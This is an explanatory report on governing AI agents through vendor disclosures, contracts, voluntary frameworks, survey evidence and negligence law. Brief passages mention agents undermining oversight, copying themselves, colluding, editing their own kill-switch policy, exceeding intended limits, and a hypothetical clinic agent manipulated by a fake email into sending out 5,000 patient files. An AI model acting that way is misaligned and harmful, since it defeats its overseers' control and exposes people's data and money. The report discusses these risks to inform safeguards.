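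Vendors publish security certificates more often than safety results, but the two cover different things. HubSpot, for example, lists certifications and a test by an outside security firm but doesn't publish the test's method or results. For the accounts-payable agent, a useful disclosure would name the model version and tools the vendor tested, the number of false supplier emails it tried, and how many led to a changed bank account. The buyer could then repeat the test with its own invoices.

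### Model changes and contract terms

Replacing an agent's model can alter its risk and make old test results unreliable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also lists changes to the agent's tools, credentials and environment among the causes. IMDA recommends that companies decide in advance which changes require a review. A small change to the instructions might need only a light check, while a new model might need a full review.

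A deployer can follow this advice only if it knows about the change. Nine of the 30 agents in the index let customers choose among models from different providers, but Breeze selects the model automatically. If a company needs ten working days to repeat its tests, the contract should give it at least that much notice and let it keep the old version in the meantime. Urgent security repairs are a reasonable exception, since the old version may be more dangerous. The vendor should still tell customers at once, so they can lower the agent's payment limit until they finish testing.

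The contract also settles, at least between the two companies, who bears a loss. An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover certain losses or claims that the other faces. A liability cap limits the total it will pay. Suppose the accounts-payable company pays its vendor $2,500 a month and the contract caps liability at a year's fees. If a defect in the vendor's software caused the $380,000 loss, the vendor would owe at most $30,000, leaving the company with

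$380,000 − $30,000 = $350,000

The indemnity might not apply, because many indemnities cover only claims by outsiders, and the supplier is asking for money the company already owed it. The company would do better with a term that specifically covers payments misdirected by a software fault and has its own, higher cap.

Vendors can fairly argue for liability caps because they cannot see how much money each customer's agent can access, and a $2,500 monthly fee does not pay for unlimited insurance. If the vendor will not raise the cap, the company can lower the agent's total daily payment limit to reduce the amount at risk. It should also ask for terms that cost the vendor less, such as keeping logs for a fixed period and helping with investigations. These terms do not bind the supplier or the company's customers, who did not sign the contract, and a court may divide the loss differently.

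### Guidance written for agents

Three guides published in 2026 deal with agents more directly than the AI RMF does. The closest to the AI RMF is the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which extends NIST's framework. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes the profile's controls as specific to systems that make independent decisions. The profile covers risks that a company using only the AI RMF might overlook, such as agents that undermine oversight, copy themselves or collude.

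Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that these risks are real but argues that the profile's controls work only if the risks do not materialise. This objection is strong when the shutdown switch is in software that the agent can edit, but weaker when the switch cancels the agent's payment credentials from a system the agent cannot reach. A company using the profile should therefore check where each control runs, as well as whether it exists.

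The *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) is a guide for state and local government from the Urban Institute, a US research organisation. It is for people who build agents for non-experts, such as a chatbot that helps residents apply for benefits, and not for agencies that simply buy a general AI tool for all their staff. Its principles include oversight and ownership, and an accessible audit trail. It has separate guides for internal and public-facing agents, and a section that matches types of change to a path for review. Under the playbook, builders who cannot meet every goal should record which ones they have missed and why, and plan how to close the gaps. This is more demanding than the AI RMF's entry on recording risks that a company will not measure, because it adds a plan to address them.

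Singapore's framework assigns duties most precisely. Under Govern 2.1 of the AI RMF, a company documents its roles but decides what they are, while IMDA suggests specific ones. Senior leaders define the permitted uses and the limits on data access, product teams test and monitor the agent, security teams attack it to find weaknesses, and users report problems. The framework also separates model developers, platform providers, tool providers and the companies that assemble the final product, which helps a deployer work out what to ask of each. It recommends giving users a human contact for complaints about an agent's decisions, so the customer with the cracked kettle would know whom to contact.

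IMDA presents its division of responsibilities between teams as an illustration. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework gives deployers no power over their vendors. If a vendor will not provide adequate logs or access controls, IMDA advises the deployer to consider another product, build its own or keep the agent away from sensitive data.

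## Whether organisations follow voluntary frameworks and behave better for it

A company that says it follows the AI RMF may not do what the framework recommends, and doing so may not reduce harm. Surveys show roughly how many companies say they use such guidance, but they are weaker evidence of what those companies do and very little evidence of whether customers are safer. The best evidence on whether voluntary frameworks reduce harm comes from older industries, especially chemicals.

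### What companies say they use

In a 2025 survey of business leaders by Stanford's AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, 33% said the AI RMF influenced their organisation's decisions on responsible AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives higher figures for the standard ISO/IEC 42001 (36%), the EU's AI Act (43%) and the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR (60%). The survey left out China. It also doesn't show how closely organisations follow the framework, since a manager could truthfully report its influence after using very little of it.

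The *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2024) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that 42% used the AI RMF to manage AI risk. Its survey dates from 2023 and asked a different question, so the lower figure for 2025 does not show a decline. In a survey by ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, a similar share, 45%, said they used NIST's voluntary privacy framework.

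*Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, draws on information from nearly 3,000 companies. According to the UN Innovation Network, 44% of them reported having an AI strategy, but only one in ten had publicly committed to a governance framework. Thomson Reuters adds that 72% conduct no AI impact assessments, which are central to the AI RMF's Map function. The study relies heavily on public information, so the 72% may include companies that assess their systems but don't disclose it.

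Estimates of how many companies have an AI policy depend on who is surveyed. In an EY (2026) survey of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, 98% said their company had one. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), which covered audit, security and privacy professionals, found that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive policy, up from 28% a year earlier, and that 25% had none.

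### What companies do with their agents

EY's respondents admitted that their policies often had little effect. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 91% of the companies were piloting or deploying agents, and that about half of those companies had not updated their governance to cover them. Some 47% said somebody had bypassed governance to meet a deadline, and 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their systems. These admissions are more credible than the 98% figure because executives have no obvious reason to invent them.

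Shutdown is a good test because it is clear whether a company has practised it. In a poll by ISACA (2026), 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process that it tested regularly, according to ISACA's blog. One in five did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. Some of those who did not know may work in departments that don't handle these matters.

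Senior executives may not know which controls they need. EY (2025) asked them to match controls to five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. Two-thirds of the companies let employees build or deploy their own agents, but only 60% of those had formal, organisation-wide policies for doing so. Therefore

2/3 × 40% ≈ 27%

of all the companies surveyed allowed home-made agents without such a policy.

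The sponsors of these surveys sell related products and services, such as EY's assurance services and ISACA's AI credentials. The consultancy Deloitte found that only 21% of 3,235 business and technology leaders thought their organisation had a mature model for governing agents. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the software company AvePoint, found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. It concludes that organisations are looking for a "trust layer" of the kind such companies sell. Sponsors benefit from alarming results, while the executives surveyed have a reason to flatter their employers. These biases would skew the results in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell from the surveys which is larger.

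Official statistics are not produced to sell anything, but they cover agents in less detail. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) questioned businesses between August and December 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24% of those had practices to manage its cyber risks, according to Intertek's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026*. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that a third had no plans to introduce any. The 31% includes businesses that were only considering AI, so the share with such practices could well be higher among actual users.

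Interviews give a more reassuring picture. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports interviews with practitioners at 25 organisations in 11 countries. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy, and many required agents to stop at set points for human approval. Organisations mostly used agents where they could check the results and where mistakes were limited or reversible. The sample is small and illustrative, and organisations with careless practices are less likely to agree to discuss them.

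The surveys record what people say about their employers, and nobody checked the answers against an agent's permissions or logs. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports that 78% of nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. This survey measured only confidence, so some of those organisations might well pass.

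### The White House commitments

Researchers have examined AI companies' promises more rigorously. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company and indicator, two researchers independently looked for evidence in what the company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on each indicator its documents showed it had met, and 0 on the rest.

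The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The weakest area was protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this area as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is possible, because with 11 zeros and a top score of 66.7% the average cannot exceed 20.8%.

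Companies scored next lowest on reporting by outsiders, with an average of 34.4%. The indicators measured whether companies pay people who find flaws in their systems, and half of the companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many companies passed only because they made no models that generate either.

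A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. A company may also have good reasons to keep its security measures private. The scores therefore measure whether an outsider can confirm that a company kept its commitments.

Vague wording made the commitments harder to check. The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores (24%), partly because phrases such as "advancing privacy" could mean many things. The AI RMF's subcategories are often just as general, so two auditors could easily disagree about whether a refund shop had achieved one.

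The study does not establish whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The members may have taken the commitments more seriously, or they may already have been doing the work in July 2023. The results also concern developers more than deployers. The shop has no model weights to protect, and a perfect score for its vendor would not show whether the shop's clerks can stop the refund agent.

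### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The surveys conflict on how common harm is. In the AI Index survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2025, the same share as in 2024. In EY's survey, 36% reported an AI incident with material negative effects. A quarter of the organisations in the AI Index survey thought their responsible-AI policies had reduced incidents, but they were judging their own policies, and the survey had no comparison group.

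The chemical industry offers a proper comparison. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against the whole industry. In 1989 the US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt it.

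Like the AI RMF, the programme told companies which activities to carry out but not what results to achieve. One code required continuing reductions in waste but let each company decide how much, much as NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

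*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. The comparison was possible because US law required factories to report their toxic emissions to the government. The data covered 1987 to 1996 and included 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, using the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting. One pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They also estimated how much a facility of a given size, making a given product, would normally emit. If a plant was predicted to emit 1,000 weighted units and emitted 1,200, it counted as 200 units dirtier than its peers. This prevents a large fibre plant from looking worse than a small gas plant merely because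 of its size and product.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. In their main analysis, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. They are therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement.

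The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period. Non-members improved too, so someone who looked only at members might have wrongly credited Responsible Care for the drop. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If a shop adopts the AI RMF and its misdirected refunds fall by half, the cause may be a better model that every other shop also received.

King and Lenox mention a more favourable interpretation of their results. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, and the programme may have contributed by drawing attention to them. They also note that members may have reported emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study covers one programme in one country and measures routine emissions, not accidents.

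### Free riding and joining for reputation

Voluntary schemes often protect a reputation that companies share. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company then has a reason to free ride, letting others do the work.

Suppose ten equal-sized vendors sell refund agents. Better testing would cost a vendor £100,000 and make customers trust such agents more, adding £300,000 to the profits of the ten vendors together, or £30,000 each. A vendor that tests alone loses £70,000. If all ten test, each gains

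10 × £30,000 − £100,000 = £200,000

Every vendor would like the others to test, but none gains by running its own tests. A vendor with half the market would gain from testing even if nobody else did it, because its share of the £300,000 would be £150,000. That helps explain why large chemical companies such as DuPont supported Responsible Care, and perhaps why the largest AI developers scored best on the White House commitments.

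Companies with poor records, by contrast, may join because membership makes them look like everyone else, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". An accused company can also cite its participation as evidence that it was not negligent. Economists call it adverse selection when bad performers are the keenest to join, and moral hazard when members make less effort because the label already protects them.

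The AI RMF is less exposed to some of these problems because NIST has no membership list and awards no badge, so a careless company gains less by claiming to follow it. But this also means nobody can expel that company or embarrass it at a members' meeting.

### Outside checks and the threat of regulation

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions administered by "informed outsiders". They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear plants police one another. The institute has twice given its assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's finding that the scheme greatly reduced the risk of accidents. However, the scheme also involved fewer companies than Responsible Care, and they faced less competition, so the regulator's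 role may not fully explain the improvement.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' scheme | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company | The industry's institute, backed by a regulator | The company, or an auditor it chooses to hire |
| Penalty | Expulsion, never used | The regulator can order a shutdown | None in the framework itself |
| Evidence for outsiders | Public emissions records | The regulator's inspections | Whatever the company publishes |

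Responsible Care later added outside checks. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry replied to Lenox by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. He also cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care to improve. Neither account gives figures for how much these changes reduced members' emissions.

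EY's survey gives a little evidence that reviews are useful for AI. Of the companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and Neely reports that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. EY sells such reviews, and finding problems doesn't prove that losses were prevented, though companies probably can't fix problems they never look for.

Outsiders also need information, and agents differ from chemicals most in how much of it is available. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because both had to report their emissions. Repeating their study on refund agents would require comparable records of misdirected payments and of which shops follow the AI RMF. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from fewer than 100 a year until 2022, but it depends on sources such as journalists and does not count the agents in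 use, so the rise could reflect more dangerous systems, more systems or more reporting.

### The case for voluntary schemes

Speed is a strong argument for voluntary schemes. Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, and eight more signed that September, without legislation. Wang and colleagues also credit voluntary measures with letting companies try different methods and making it easier to align practice between countries with different laws. The commitments also proved fairly durable, remaining in place after President Biden's executive order on AI was rescinded.

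Voluntary schemes can also help prepare for legislation. Under the White House commitments, companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps* (2026) notes that California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Such laws are easier to draft when companies already share a vocabulary for inventories, tests and incidents. But an industry may also adopt a code to avoid legislation. Nash observes that US trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public and government distrust.

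Guidance without sanctions works best when the company itself benefits from following it. King and Lenox accept that a scheme can spread good practice this way, since a company needs no threat to adopt a method that saves it money. The accounts-payable company that lost $380,000 to a thief has a strong reason to adopt a rule about checking new bank details. The shop whose agent sends a £40 refund to a stranger has much less reason to improve, because the customer bears the loss unless she complains and somebody makes the shop pay.

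## How voluntary guidance becomes a legal standard of care

Someone harmed by a company's carelessness can sue it for negligence. The AI RMF does not create that right, but it can help a court decide whether the company was careless. This matters particularly in the United States. Och, of the law firm Hogan Lovells, points out that no comprehensive federal law lets people sue over harm from AI, so claimants increasingly rely on older doctrines such as negligence.

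### The four steps of a negligence claim

The customer who lost a £40 refund would do better to sue for breach of contract, because many American courts reject negligence claims over purely financial losses. Negligence applies more clearly to property damage. Suppose a warehouse stores frozen medicines for hospitals and uses an agent to save on electricity by cooling more at night, when power is cheap. The job requires temperature changes of a degree or two, but the agent's credentials let it change any setting in the building. One night a freezer thaws, and a hospital loses $5 million of medicine.

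The hospital has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The warehouse owed the hospital a duty of care because it had taken charge of the hospital's property. It breached that duty if its precautions fell below the standard of care, which is what a court expects of a reasonable company in the same position. The damage is the spoiled medicine, and to prove causation the hospital has to show that proper precautions would have prevented it.

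These steps stay the same when software makes the decision. In *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability*, Wagner (2026) expects some defendants to argue that an advisory AI tool's recommendation dilutes their responsibility, but says the tool does not change the basic analysis. Och similarly observes that these cases focus on human judgement, such as how people chose, monitored and constrained a system.

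A voluntary framework matters mainly at the second step, breach. In many states, violating a safety statute can establish breach automatically. The AI RMF is not a statute, so a jury can only weigh it as evidence. An expert for the hospital might testify that careful companies follow NIST's recommendations to write down what a system is for and make sure they can switch it off, and that the warehouse did neither. If the warehouse did both, its expert could cite the framework in its defence.

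The framework's general wording makes it less useful to both sides. The hospital's best argument is that the agent should not have had access to every setting, but no subcategory requires narrow permissions. NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue would help more because it includes a control on least privilege. Causation also limits the framework's use. If the warehouse had no inventory of its AI systems, it fell short of the framework, but an inventory would not have prevented the freezer from warming.

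### Common practice and the tugboat case

A company might argue that it did what everyone else in its industry does. The leading American case on this argument is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed a forecast that had sent other tugs to shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time.

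The court still held the tugs' owner responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is often a fair measure of reasonable care, but that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts ultimately decide what care is required, and some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Similarly, few organisations in ISACA's poll regularly tested a documented shutdown process, but the warehouse could not excuse the lack of one merely by showing that most companies had none either. For the same reason, the AI RMF does not set an upper limit on what a court may expect. A jury could find the warehouse negligent for omitting a cheap, well-known control that would have saved the medicine, even if the warehouse had achieved all 72 of the framework's outcomes.

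Good practice can still help a defendant win. Seampoint's *Why Companies Lose AI Liability Cases* describes *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It gave weight to the company's warnings that answers might be wrong and to expert testimony that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce errors. But the case concerned defamation by a chatbot, and an on-screen warning is little help when an agent acts without anyone reading it. Leading the industry is also a weaker defence if the whole industry is behind, as the tug companies were.

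### The Carroll Towing formula

Hand offered a way to decide which precautions a company owes in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the employee who should have been aboard was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

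B < P × L

When a precaution reduces the risk without eliminating it, the right comparison is with the loss that it prevents. Suppose that for $60,000 a year the warehouse could buy a runtime check that refused any command that might thaw the medicine. This would cut the yearly chance of a $5 million loss from 2% to 0.5%:

Expected loss without the check: 2% × $5,000,000 = $100,000

Expected loss with the check: 0.5% × $5,000,000 = $25,000

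Expected loss prevented: $100,000 − $25,000 = $75,000

The check prevents more expected loss than it costs, so a warehouse that omits it is negligent under the formula. A night engineer would cost another $30,000 and reduce the chance of loss from 0.5% to 0.1%, preventing only $20,000 of expected loss, so the warehouse has no duty to the hospital to hire one.

A warehouse that buys the check without hiring the engineer has therefore taken due care, but an expected loss of $25,000 a year remains. Medicine would still spoil once every 200 years on average, and the hospital would then lose $5 million and have no negligence claim. With thousands of such warehouses, this would happen to some hospital every year.

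Hawthorne writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, an analysis for the legal news service Law360, that if reasonable care in using agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties, AI companies and users must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework for the harm. Careful drivers also cause accidents, so the remaining risk is not unique to AI, though its size may differ. The main alternative is strict liability, under which the warehouse would pay even though it had taken care.

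Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, applying negligence law to companies that develop and release foundation models, the general-purpose models underlying most agents. He considers negligence the common law's most general and flexible basis for a claim. That flexibility helps when technology changes faster than legislation, but it makes the result of any one case harder to predict.

### When nobody knows the probability

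The calculation above depends on the 2% figure, and no warehouse has enough experience with agents to know it. Suppose both sides' experts agree that the check would remove three-quarters of the risk. If the hospital's expert puts the original yearly risk at 3%, the check prevents $112,500 of expected loss and the warehouse was negligent to omit it. If the warehouse's expert puts it at 0.4%, the check prevents only $15,000 and the warehouse did nothing wrong. The turning point is

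$60,000 ÷ (75% × $5,000,000) = 1.6%

By the rule of thumb used earlier for test cases, a warehouse operator would need about 188 years without an accident to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 1.6%. The operators of forty similar warehouses could pool that much experience in under five years, but their vendors would probably have replaced the models by then.

In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), Hand acknowledged that only the burden of care, of the three quantities, can ever be estimated in numbers, and often even that cannot. In practice, a judge asks the jury whether the company acted reasonably, and the jury need not calculate anything. Guidance then becomes more influential, because a jury without a reliable probability will look for another measure of what a careful company does.

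Das (2026), in *Decoding Duty of Care in the Agentic AI Era*, advises companies to be ready to show that they followed best practices to a reasonable extent and weighed risks and benefits before deployment. Das works for Qualys, a security company with an interest in such preparation, but the advice fits the formula. A warehouse that recorded a range of estimates and its reasons for rejecting the check would be easier to defend than one that never considered it. However, the claimant has to prove negligence, so a complete lack of data can also favour a defendant.

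Most of this uncertainty disappears when a precaution is cheap. Suppose an administrator could spend two hours, at a cost of $200, removing the agent's access to settings it did not need. The warehouse would have a duty to take that precaution if it lowered the yearly chance of a $5 million loss by more than one in 25,000. An expert would struggle to argue that the reduction was smaller than that. Unnecessary access is therefore one of the easier failings to prove negligent, even though the AI RMF has no specific rule against it.

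### Whether an agent's act was foreseeable

A company is generally liable in negligence only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. Suppose the warehouse had bought the runtime check, which blocked dangerous temperatures, but the agent misread the electricity prices and scheduled six defrosting cycles in one night. Each command was normal by itself, but together they thawed the medicine. The warehouse's lawyers would argue that nobody could have foreseen this.

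Developers make a similar argument. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, writes that AI companies often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects the main difficulty to arise when developers call a harm unforeseeable because the chain of events was new, complex or obscure. Abungu argues that this reasoning misplaces responsibility.

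Others regard unpredictable behaviour as a known risk. In *AI Tort Liability*, the retired judge MacKenzie (2025) argues that American courts can handle harm from agents with the principles they have used for more than a century to assess dangerous conduct and foreseeability. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, another Law360 analysis, Monroy warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. He therefore advises companies to document their risk controls, even for cases where a system exceeds its intended limits.

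Official guidance supports this second view. NIST, NSA and CISA defined control incidents in October 2026, so a company that deploys an agent after that can hardly claim it had no warning about uninstructed actions. A NIST workshop report in November also covered harm from unintended actions. Earlier incidents count as warnings too. Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law* uses the PocketOS deletion to show how an apparently sensible purchase can end in a lawsuit.

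Much of the disagreement comes from how specifically each side describes the harm. American courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not its exact cause. The hospital should win this point under that test, because anyone would predict that an agent in charge of freezers might let something thaw, even if few would predict six defrosting cycles caused by a misread electricity price.

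But a description can also be too broad. If "an agent may do something harmful" were enough, every accident would be foreseeable, because that is true of every agent. Foreseeing the general danger shows only that the warehouse should have taken reasonable precautions against it. The hospital still has to identify a specific precaution, such as an alarm that calls an employee when a freezer warms up, whatever the cause.

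A company's own risk assessment can strengthen the claim against it. In 2026, Meta lost two cases over harm to young users. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* attributes both losses largely to internal documents the claimants obtained, including employees' warnings that Meta had disregarded. Under the AI RMF's Map function, the warehouse would write down the likely effects of a failure. If it wrote that the agent could thaw freezers and then did nothing, the hospital's lawyers would show that page to the jury.

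The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* notes that this prospect may lead companies to study and document less. That would be risky for the warehouse, since a jury may also think badly of a company that never looked for problems. But a manager who has no money to fix a problem has some reason not to put it in writing. The law could address this by rewarding companies that look for problems and fix them.

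### State laws that reward following a framework

A safe harbour protects a company that can show it followed a named practice. Texas offers one under its AI governance act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as protecting anyone who substantially complies with the AI RMF or a similar standard. The statute's text, in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), is narrower and protects a defendant that discovers its own violation in one of several ways, such as testing or feedback from others.

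An internal review is another of those ways, but only if the defendant substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for AI risk. The defendant has to show both that it complied and that its review found the violation. The act does not define substantial compliance. It also gives no grace period when NIST issues a new version, though NIST's December 2026 draft of the main framework is not yet final.

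The safe harbour applies only when the state attorney general sues for penalties under the act, which range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation. Most of the act's prohibitions concern intentional conduct, such as using AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A warehouse that thawed medicine by accident would not have violated them, and the safe harbour would not protect it from the hospital's negligence claim.

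Colorado repealed a comparable reward before it took effect. The state's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026), companies that followed the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 would have received a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court would assume they had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the act's replacement on 14 May 2026, after industry pushback and a lawsuit by x.AI, and that the new law drops the duty of care and the required risk programmes.

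The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST, and complying with it is no defence under any other law. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. A company must tell people when it uses such a system, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and keep records for at least three years. Where commercially reasonable, it must also offer review by a trained person who can override the decision and doesn't simply defer to the system. The law probably wouldn't cover the refund agent or the freezer agent.

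Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027, a date Zweifel-Keegan repeated in late November. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the attorney general's office plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but objects that this statement does not bind the office. He asks that companies get at least 12 months to comply after the final rules come out.

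Ohio's safe harbour is older and concerns cybersecurity. LexisNexis' *Ohio Law Provides Legal Safe Harbor for Compliant Cybersecurity Programs* explains that since November 2018 companies have had a defence against tort claims that blame a data breach on poor security controls. To qualify under the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements*, a company must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The recognised frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53, but not the AI RMF.

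The Ohio Revised Code's *Reasonable conformance* ties the defence to the current version of the framework. FindLaw's *Ohio Revised Code Title XIII. Commercial Transactions § 1354.03* adds that a company relying on several frameworks has a year to conform to the new versions when two or more of them change. The company has to prove its defence. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* warns that this may be difficult because NIST's frameworks have no standard certification process.

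| | Texas | Colorado | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI | Automated decisions | Cybersecurity |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since November 2018 |
| What following a framework protects against | The attorney general's penalties under the act | Nothing | Tort claims over data breaches |
| What the company must show | Substantial compliance, and an internal review that found the violation | Not applicable | A written programme that it maintained and followed |
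| Would a paper programme protect a company whose agent has excess access? | Not by itself | No | Probably not |

Ohio's requirement that a company comply with its own programme is the most useful of these conditions for agents. Suppose a clinic's written policy limits all software to the access it needs, but its scheduling agent can open every patient's file. A fake email causes the agent to send 5,000 files to a stranger. The clinic created a suitable programme but did not follow it, so its defence should fail. If the policy had never mentioned access, the patients could argue that it did not reasonably conform to SP 800-53, which covers access.

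### What safe harbours encourage

Safe harbours can give companies a reason to follow a voluntary framework they would otherwise ignore, but companies will choose the cheapest way to qualify. Safe harbours also reduce the uncertainty of a jury trial, which matters when nobody knows how likely an accident is.

Suppose the warehouse operator had no safe harbour and had to pay for every loss its negligence caused. Without the runtime check, it could expect to pay $100,000 a year in damages. Installing the check would cost $60,000 and count as due care, so the operator would install it.

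Now suppose a state shields any warehouse from liability if it has a written AI programme, which costs $15,000 a year to maintain. The warehouse saves $45,000 by maintaining the programme instead of running the check. The yearly chance of spoiled medicine stays at 2%, and the hospitals bear the whole expected loss of $100,000. Although meant to encourage care, the law would remove the warehouse's financial reason to run the check.

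If the state protected only warehouses that had both the paperwork and a working check, qualifying would cost $75,000. Some warehouses would pay the extra $15,000 to avoid arguing about probabilities in front of a jury, and the medicine would be safer. The value of a safe harbour depends on whether its conditions include the controls that prevent harm. This is a serious problem for agents because the AI RMF leaves the choice of those controls to each company.

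The threat of liability also has to be real. If hospitals recovered their losses only half the time, perhaps because they could not prove which company was at fault, the warehouse's expected damages would fall to $50,000. It would then save money by skipping the check and have no reason to spend $75,000 on a demanding safe harbour, though the $15,000 version would still be attractive. Legislators who want to reward good practice should require evidence that controls work, such as the results of a test attack on the agent's permissions, and should withhold protection from a company whose agent had access it did not need.

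### Contracts, bank examiners and insurance

Buyers can make a voluntary framework binding by writing it into a contract. If the hospital's storage agreement requires the warehouse to limit its agent's access, the warehouse breaches the contract by failing to do so. The hospital doesn't have to prove what a reasonable warehouse would do, and it can usually claim financial losses that negligence law might exclude. Governments and large companies can impose such terms on many suppliers at once.

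How much the hospital gains depends on the contract's wording. A promise to "align with the AI RMF" is hard to break, because the framework lets each company set its own risk tolerance. A promise to test the off switch every three months and send the hospital the results is much easier to enforce. Small customers rarely have the bargaining power to get such a term, and the patients who need the medicine are not parties to the contract.

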